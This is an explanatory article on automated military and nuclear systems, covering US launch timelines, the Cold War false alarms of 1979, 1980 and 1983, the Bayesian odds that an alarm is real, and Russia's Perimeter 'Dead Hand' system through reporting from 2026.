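# Automated nuclear weapons and robotic warfare: the risks of military systems that act without human control

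## How nuclear launch decisions are made, and what human control means

Some military systems can warn of an attack, choose a target or open fire with little or no human decision. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Many warships carry guns that can shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's command, and armies now use software that proposes targets for commanders to approve. Nuclear-armed states also use machines for some of the work involving their nuclear weapons, above all detecting a missile attack. The risk in all of these systems is that the machine is wrong and nobody notices in time to stop it.

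A handful of people would have minutes to judge whether a warning of nuclear attack was real. If they launched missiles in response, they could not recall them.

### Deterrence and second strike

States with nuclear weapons rely on them mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. The threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. To secure it, the United States spreads its warheads across intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombers.

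These forces differ in how long they can wait. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, found no credible threat to American submarines on patrol, so a president need not hurry to use them. Bombers can take off and move elsewhere if the warning comes early enough. Missiles in silos can't be moved, so if a large attack is heading for them, the president can either fire them within minutes or expect to lose many of them.

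Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's leader being able to reach its nuclear forces. Each nuclear state therefore maintains a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the sensors, people, procedures and links it uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the US system as a patchwork that grew over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

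Officials hold this network to what they call the always/never requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon must ever go off by accident or without such an order. These two demands conflict. Spare communication links, fast procedures and automatic equipment help with "always", while the locks, codes and human checks that help with "never" also slow down a launch.

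Until 1957, the United States mainly feared bombers, which needed hours to arrive, and it had just completed a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic to detect them. By that year, the Soviet Union had an ICBM that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, leaving much less time to decide how to respond. The Arctic radars could not detect it. The Air Force completed radars that could detect ICBMs in 1961 and added infrared satellites in the 1970s. Better sensors made the warning earlier and more reliable, but the flight still takes about half an hour.

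### From detection to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Advisers can argue against the order, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority.

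*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of what would follow if Russia fired a land-based missile. Bruce Blair was a former launch officer in the American missile force and a long-standing critic of its procedures. He reconstructed the timeline as an outsider, so its timings may be inexact, but the order of the steps agrees with official descriptions.

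Detection takes about one minute. Infrared satellites pick up the hot exhaust while the missile's engines are still burning and send the data to warning teams at several headquarters. These include NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

By minute four the teams must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. Human analysts make this assessment, weighing the international situation along with the sensor data. They also apply a rule called dual phenomenology, under which an attack counts as credible only if two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, both detect it. But ground radars pick up the missiles only ten to fifteen minutes into the flight, so on Blair's timeline the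 president hears of the attack before the radars can confirm it.

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach to an emergency conference. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff should all join. But Blair (2018) wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in exercises and real missile alerts over the previous decade, sometimes no adviser joined, which left the president and the head of Strategic Command alone on the call.

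At about minute nine, the head of Strategic Command takes roughly a minute to describe to the president the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly how many civilians in Russia would die. The president can choose from a book of prepared war plans, which a military aide carries in a satchel called the "football". The president can deliberate until about minute seventeen, and can always choose to wait or not to respond.

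The president needs no more than half a minute to tell the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out and prove their identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". (After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw his card out with his clothes, and the FBI recovered it from a bin.) By minute twenty, the war room has sent a message to the submarines, silos and bombers. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

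The crews check the message against codes in their own safes. By minute twenty-two the silo crews have set the targets and sent the launch signals, and the missiles leave over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes twenty-seven and thirty. American submarines start firing at around minute thirty-five. This later start fits an estimate by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, that the launch process takes two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. Bombers attack eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

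Once the message has gone out, nobody can effectively reverse it. Strategic Command could try to send a termination order, but Blair thought it would almost certainly arrive too late.

Estimates of the president's decision time within the half hour vary. Blair's timeline leaves seven minutes, and his earlier article gives six or less in some situations. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at under ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to establish that the attack is real and to launch the ICBMs, which leaves two to three minutes at best. No state has ever carried out the whole sequence in a real attack, so these estimates are all calculated from procedures and exercises.

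A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in as little as ten to fifteen minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). In Blair's timeline for a half-hour flight, the steps up to the end of the briefing take ten minutes, and those from the president's decision to the launch signals take another five. At that pace, a fifteen-minute flight would leave no time for deliberation, and a ten-minute flight would end just as the briefing did. The people involved would have to shorten or skip steps, and Blair wrote that the briefing can shrink to thirty seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles from submarines might escape detection altogether, in which case there would be no decision to make before the explosion.

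### Launch on warning and the pressure to automate

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. American officials often call this "launch under attack." According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified government records, the option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 had already called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarines that might hit American missile silos first.

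Defenders of the option say it strengthens deterrence. Chambers and colleagues argue that a surprise attack looks less promising if Russia cannot count on destroying the silo missiles on the ground. They also point out that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. In their view, a president would feel strong pressure to use it only during a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

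Blair's objection was about practice. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that commanders had never accepted the idea of absorbing the first wave and had built a process that pushed the president towards launching before it arrived. Blair believed that exercises still worked this way in 2018. A year later, Chambers and colleagues reported that planners had made training scenarios more balanced and the conferences more conversational. Both accounts can be true, since a written policy of waiting does not stop officers from rehearsing a quick launch.

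According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a president deciding in haste might fail to respond to a real attack or might respond to a false warning, and warning systems have produced false alarms more than once. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a proposal called "decide under attack", which would let the president order retaliation immediately but have the military carry it out later.

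Russia faces the same missile flight times as the United States, and in 2015 the Union of Concerned Scientists said both countries kept missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning. China did not at the time, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reported a debate within China about steps that included a system to detect an incoming attack, and warned that false alarms are more common while a warning system is new. That account is ten years old, and China's posture may have changed since.

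Short warning times also create pressure to automate, because any minute a computer saves in detection, assessment or transmission gives the president another minute to decide. Early-warning systems are already partly automated. Software applies rules to recognise a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). But Chambers and colleagues estimate that even a perfect detection system would add only seconds or minutes. Most of the time between detection and launch is spent on people assessing, briefing, deliberating and checking codes, so a state that wanted to save much more of it would have to remove those people from the process.

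The fear that a first strike might kill the president adds to the pressure. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan prepared for this by authorising military commanders in advance to release nuclear weapons. According to Blair, the United States rolled back this arrangement at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union relied partly on machinery to deal with the same danger to its own leaders.

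### What human control means

Automation means that a machine carries out a task by rules that people set beforehand, as a thermostat does. Autonomy usually means that the machine has a goal and chooses how to pursue it, including in situations its designers did not spell out. There is no sharp line between the two, and military usage often ignores the distinction. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human input, however simple or sophisticated its program.

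A decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or recommends actions while a person formally decides. In 2019, the US Air Force was leading work on a tool to show a president the state of a nuclear crisis on a screen. Such a tool cannot fire anything, but it can still shape the decision because a president with a few minutes to decide has little else to rely on.

Officials and researchers describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A human is in the loop when the system cannot attack a target until a person has selected or approved it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a matching Defense Department definition from 2012. With a remotely piloted drone, for example, software may hold the aircraft steady, but a crew at a distant base studies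 the video, picks the target and releases the weapon.

A human is on the loop when the system attacks on its own but a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, a warship's close-in gun finds an approaching missile by radar, tracks it and fires, while a sailor stands by to stop the gun. A human is out of the loop when the system attacks on its own and nobody can intervene in time. A landmine is an example, since the soldier who buried it may be far away or dead when somebody steps on it.

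A crew can move the same naval gun between these positions by setting it to wait for permission or to fire by itself. Human control also depends on speed. If the approaching object is seconds away and the sailor cannot tell whether it is a missile or a friendly aircraft, the power to stop the gun is of little use.

A system can be fully automatic without any artificial intelligence (AI). A basic mine, for example, needs only a pressure plate and a detonator. Mishra and Reiner define AI broadly enough to include rule-based warning software, but a narrower definition that covers only programs that learn from data would exclude it. Nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose logic they can predict and verify. Predictable rules can still be wrong, and a fixed rule will fail in the same way every time it meets a case that its author overlooked.

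A person can also be formally in the loop and decide nothing. A silo missile cannot launch without its crew, but the crew's task is to compare codes. If the codes match, the crew assumes that the order came from the president, and it cannot judge whether the attack that prompted the order is real. An analyst who approves a computer's proposed targets every few seconds, with no time to investigate any of them, has no more say than the crew. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can turn a required human approval into a formality without any change to the rules.

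A president with six minutes to decide and a list of prepared options would still count as a "human in the loop." Critics who find that test too weak prefer the standard of "meaningful human control," but participants in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons disagree about what it means.

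## The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The American crews who watched for a Soviet missile attack dealt with false signals every day. Their infrared satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect any launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat on the ground and in the atmosphere. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* how the crews sorted these signals in telephone conferences at three levels.

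The lowest level, the missile display conference, connected the duty officers of four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's war room and its backup in Maryland. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. A more serious warning led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

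Four threat assessment conferences took place between January 1979 and June 1980. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, received these calls at home. One followed a real launch, a Soviet training exercise in which one missile at first seemed able to reach Alaska or Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. Another came at four in the morning, after a radar misidentified a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a missile from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. The other two conferences followed false attack data in NORAD's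 own computers.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. The computer automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, operators could not dismiss it as they had earlier ones because it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and because it appeared at several posts at once and so did not look like a local fault.

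The pattern was convincing because programmers had designed it as a realistic test. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

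Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident to the president's adviser. The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as NORAD's processed version, and their officers noticed within a minute that the two did not match. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and showed no missiles from submarines. The threat assessment conference declared the warning false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and adds that the test data ran for three.

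By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better access to the records, but he was trying to reassure the president.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom had doubts about warning data that autumn. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he argued that the warning systems were not good enough to justify firing missiles on an electronic warning.

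### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as real attack warnings, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In late May 1980, equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because their own screens received data by another route and they had no display of the outgoing messages.

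*False Missile Alert* (1980), the Department of Defense report from Brown to Carter, describes the first sign of trouble, on 28 May. A screen at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at the Maryland post showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD started a technical investigation, but nobody raised an alert.

The fault returned on 3 June. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed that night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using declassified documents that disagree on some details. In his account, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:25 a.m. and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Its officers apparently called NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. At 2:27, the duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.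 A minute later NORAD reported that all was clear, and at 2:29 the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

At 2:31, the same screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. At 2:37, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and two minutes later the duty officer there called a missile display conference. Then 220 ICBMs appeared, all of which had supposedly already hit their targets.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers by now had three reasons to disbelieve the screens. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, also records no detection by any sensor. NORAD had judged the data false by about 2:40.

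Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. The senators accepted the explanation that he wanted to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig finds that too generous, because the officers had enough information to stop before the first conference. The threat assessment conference triggered its own procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD gave its formal "no" at 2:54, the conference ended at 2:57, and the Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

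A well-known phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, may also have come that night. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Podvig links it to 3 June. The hour and the jump from about 200 missiles to about 2,000 both fit June better. If the call did come in June, NORAD had already rejected the missile counts when Brzezinski nearly called the president.

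To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again, with new software meant to catch the error. The error came back on 6 June, and the software did not catch it. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, while the Pentagon's showed six missiles. Bomber crews again started their engines. NORAD rejected the data within four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

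Investigators blamed the 1980 false alarms on a chip that cost 46 cents. But NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and the stray 2s attributed to it do not explain the counts of six and 9,000 missiles. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributed the problems to years of poor management and computers unsuited to the task.

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, took the missile numbers out of its routine message and added a display of what it was sending. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

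### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

In the Soviet case, the error began in the sensor itself. The Soviet Union had recently added satellites to its early-warning radars, hoping to increase its warning of an American missile attack from about fifteen minutes to thirty. According to *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, the satellite system, Oko ("eye"), went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

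Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the bunker's computer reported that a missile had left Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. Relations with the United States were bad, and Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn might be cover for an invasion.

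Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely explanation for the 1983 alarm. The satellite on duty viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensors. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, Malmstrom Air Force Base and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another. The researchers inferred this from the geometry and could not confirm that clouds were in the right place.

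Petrov had no second satellite with a different view, so he relied mainly on what he knew about American strategy. He expected a real attack to begin with a huge barrage and did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing when the missiles should have come into view some minutes later. He reported a false alarm to his superiors, which the radar readings confirmed. The timing is less certain than for the American alarms because most of what is known about that night comes from Petrov's later account.

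An inquiry followed, and Petrov believed the investigators wanted to blame him for faults in a system the military had rushed into service. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from another angle. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

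Petrov's reasoning can be put into numbers. Let p be the chance of a real attack in some period, d the chance that the warning system detects an attack if one comes, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm in the same period. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack given alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1−p)·f)

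Suppose that in an ordinary year the chance of an attack (p) is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the system detects an attack (d) is 0.99, and the chance of a false alarm in a year without an attack (f) is 1 in 3. In 100,000 such years there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise 33,300 false alarms, so only 99 of the 33,399 alarms, or about 0.3%, would be real.

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a real attack, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. There is some evidence for the rate of false alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that the United States had had seven since 1960, or about one every two and a half years. The rate then rose to two a year, as three of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980 were about false alarms. At that rate, and with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack,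 only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

If the chance of an attack in a given week of a severe crisis were 1 in 10, then 10,000 such weeks would include 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. The weekly chance of a false alarm is 1 in 156 (the yearly figure divided by 52), so the other 9,000 weeks would produce about 58 false alarms. An alarm would then have about a 94% chance of being real.

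In both cases, the alarm is about 154 times as likely to sound in a week with an attack as in a week without one, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 154. In an ordinary week, those odds start at about 1 to 52,000 and rise only to 1 to 337, so the alarm is almost certainly false. In the crisis week, they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 17 to 1, so the alarm is probably real.

The result depends heavily on p, as these variations show. The detection rate is 0.99 in each.

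| Situation | p | f | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary year, far better sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| Tense week | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 156 | 13% |
| Serious crisis week | 1 in 100 | 1 in 156 | 61% |
| Severe crisis week | 1 in 10 | 1 in 156 | 94% |

A machine that acts whenever a signal reaches a fixed threshold would respond to the same signal in the same way in the ordinary week and the crisis week. If its designers set the threshold low enough to respond to the crisis alarm, it would also respond to the ordinary one, which is false 997 times in 1,000. If they set it high enough to be safe in ordinary times, it might fail to respond to a real attack in a crisis.

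Designers could let the threshold vary with p, but p is a judgement about another government's intentions, and no sensor measures it. Such a machine would also act most readily during a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Even at 94%, about one alarm in eighteen would be false. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the state could safely wait. A country with missiles secure at sea usually can.

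More evidence can sharply change the estimated chance of a real attack. Petrov's system reported five missiles, a pattern that was itself evidence against an attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin that way, d for that signal falls to 0.01, and the 94% chance in the crisis week drops to about 15%. If the radars then show nothing, and would miss only one real attack in 100, the chance falls to about 0.2%. In November 1979 the pattern did look like a real attack, so the evidence against one came almost entirely from the satellites and radars, which detected no missiles.

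### Whether people prevented a war

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although he is often called the man who saved the world. The computer's alerts went automatically to the General Staff, and at least three levels of command above his centre would have assessed them. Soviet forces at the time planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. A satellite warning alone would at most have led to a preliminary order to prepare for retaliation.

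In a 2006 press release, Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that no individual could have started or prevented a nuclear war. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism* disputes the release, and the mission had an interest in making the system sound safe. Forden and colleagues considered it unclear how launch authority was arranged in 1983. Petrov's report still took courage, because he contradicted a computer whose designers were proud that it made assessments in place of people. No one could know how his superiors would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack.

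Hart and Goldwater concluded that the American alarms in June had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. The machines had produced false information, and people had recognised it. This is a fair description of the outcome, since nobody took an irreversible step, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in another false alarm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension.

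The record is also too small to show that people are reliable. Brzezinski's seven false alarms and the three serious ones of 1979 and 1980 make ten, all of which people handled without disaster. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten attempts are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four. That calculation also assumes the record is a fair sample. If one of the alarms had led to a large nuclear war, there would probably be no declassified files and few surviving historians, so anyone able to study the question would find a record of successes however dangerous the alarms had been.

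People made mistakes in these incidents too. Fighters and command aircraft took off when they did not need to. On 6 June, the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers even though everyone knew that the system was producing errors. Podvig concludes from the June alarms that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers had sensor data showing no attack, but they kept following their checklists, which had no step for an officer who did not trust the screen.

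A person can also mistake a real attack for a false alarm. Brown worried that after repeated false alarms people would ignore a real one. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have failed if an enemy had first fired a few missiles at the Soviet leadership. Hart and Goldwater asked whether American officers, who coped well with stray data, could have recognised a real attack that followed it.

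Better equipment can prevent some of these errors. A second viewing angle would have exposed the reflections of 1983, and a rule that blocked any warning without support from the satellites or radars would have stopped both American alarms within seconds. But the table shows that even if better sensors cut false alarms to one a century, about nine in ten alarms in ordinary times would still be false. Engineers also have to foresee a fault before they can write a rule against it. After 3 June 1980, NORAD's engineers knew exactly which error they were looking for, but their software still let it through three days later.

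## Perimeter, the Soviet system for automatic retaliation, and proposals for an American one

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 might have led a government to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Soviet planners also feared the opposite failure, in which a decapitation strike killed their leaders, or cut them off from their missiles, before anyone could order retaliation. A state that could not respond to such a strike would have no second-strike capability, however many of its missiles survived.

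The Soviet Union built Perimeter to get a launch order to its missiles after an attack had destroyed the usual channels. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. It is a "fail-deadly" system, meaning that losing contact with the commanders is one of the conditions for launching. In a fail-safe system, by contrast, a breakdown leaves the weapons unfired, so missile crews who lose contact with their commanders do nothing.

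RBC's *What Is the “Dead Hand” (“Perimeter”) System and How Does It Work*, an explainer from a Russian news outlet, traces the project to a secret 1974 government decree. Soviet officials worried that an enemy could jam their normal communications, so they told a design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk (now Dnipro, Ukraine) to build a rocket that could broadcast the launch order in flight. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985.

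### How Perimeter is reported to work

Russia keeps the details of Perimeter secret. The fullest account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet strategic forces who helped develop the system and later described it to the American magazine Wired. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reproduces the main steps.

Perimeter normally lies dormant until a high official switches it on during a crisis. Sensors then measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory. If they detect one, the system tests the communication links to the war room of the General Staff, the top of the military command. A working link suggests that someone who can order retaliation is still alive, so the system shuts down if no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between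 15 minutes and an hour. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes at once to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

The journalist David Hoffman, author of the Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, also says that people would make the final decision on whether to launch. He describes them as three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground.

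If they chose to, they would fire command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described this stage based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A buried antenna sends the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away, in silos or on mobile launchers. The rockets fly over the country's missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the signal to fire. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their local crews.

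On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart in what seemed an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that relayed the launch order to the second, which left its silo in Kazakhstan and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The Russian account that RBC cites describes the same sequence, but with the command rocket taking off from near Polotsk, in Belarus, instead of Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, where Blair places the launch.

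### Whether a person has to give the order

The rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter, because American intelligence tracked a test and a Russian commander has confirmed that they exist. Evidence for the sensors, the link test and the bunker crew comes mostly from former insiders, who disagree about how much the system could do without human action.

In 1993 Blair described a system that was close to fully automatic. The General Staff would send it a coded message containing part of the missiles' unlock codes. Devices would then detect the explosions and the loss of contact, and compose and transmit the launch order. The command rockets would fire when they received it. A small team had to be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but possible. By 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic.

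*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, collects interviews with former Soviet officials, carried out for an American defence contractor in the early 1990s. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that a system existed that would launch all missiles automatically if its sensors registered the light, radioactivity and pressure of nuclear explosions. Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on strategic arms, said that the system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine to the head of the General Staff, said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed one but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev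 had turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, who later said that such a system existed.

Podvig, who reconstructed the American alarms of June 1980, thinks people have confused Perimeter with a separate, fully automatic system. In *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), he analysed an internal party document from 1985 and concluded that Soviet leaders had considered the automatic system but never built it. He regards Perimeter as a backup means of communication. Drawing on his work, The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that Perimeter's planners considered a version in which the rockets would launch unless a stop order arrived within a set time. They abandoned it because they might have been unable to stop the process. In the deployed version, someone at a main or reserve command post has to order the launch.

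The evidence therefore favours the view that Perimeter requires a human order. Yarynich helped to build the system, Podvig had a document from the period, and Blair moved towards their view. Podvig and Yarynich still disagree about how much automatic sensing and testing comes before the order.

The officers in Yarynich's bunker could refuse to launch, which gives them more say than a silo crew comparing codes. But they would know little more than that the sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow had stopped answering, and they might be unable to check either independently. None of these accounts gives them a deadline, though waiting would still be risky because more warheads might be on their way to the surviving missiles.

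### Perimeter in 2025 and 2026

In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the missile forces, said that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes him describing it as a way to reach launchers when an order could not get through by other means, which fits Podvig's description. In 2019 a deputy defence minister spoke of a new mobile command rocket called Sirena-M, according to *Doomsday*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine* (2026) reports that in 2020 President Putin told military chiefs that an "absolutely secure" site for controlling the strategic nuclear forces was almost finished.

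Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, used the Dead Hand as a public threat in the summer of 2025. On 1 August, President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

In September 2026, the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, reported on a command bunker called Object 1335, inside a mountain in the Urals. They had examined satellite images and about 2.5 million Russian documents. Construction expanded from 2018, and purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the investigators counted about 20,000 tonnes of steel. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) presents this as the return of the Dead Hand.

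The investigators also relied on publications by Russian officers, which The Insider summarises. V. G. Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 that work was under way at the site to put Perimeter's automation on trial duty. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

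Khalin's phrase is the best recent evidence for a fully automatic mode, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that the equipment can start a launch without a human order, or that the missiles fire without their crews once an officer gives the order, as Blair described in 1993.

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, answered that Perimeter had never gone away, and Karakayev's 2011 statement supports this. Podvig does accept that Russia built the bunker. Belkin (2026), in *Expert Kazakov*, reported that the commentator Alexander Kazakov also said Perimeter had always run around the clock and that Russia had modernised it. Neither Khalin, who is retired, nor Kazakov speaks for the Russian government. The Times admitted that it could not confirm the exact purpose of parts of the site, according to BFM.ru's *The Times: Russia Has Reactivated the “Dead Hand” Nuclear Facility* (2026). A larger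 bunker suggests that Russia wants its commanders to survive an attack, and it would be useful whether a person or a machine gave the order to retaliate.

### The case for a dead hand

The argument for such a system is that it removes an attacker's reason to strike first. If the other side has too many missiles to destroy, an attacker's best hope of escaping retaliation may be to kill the few people who can order it. Killing them would not prevent retaliation if the system could send the order without them.

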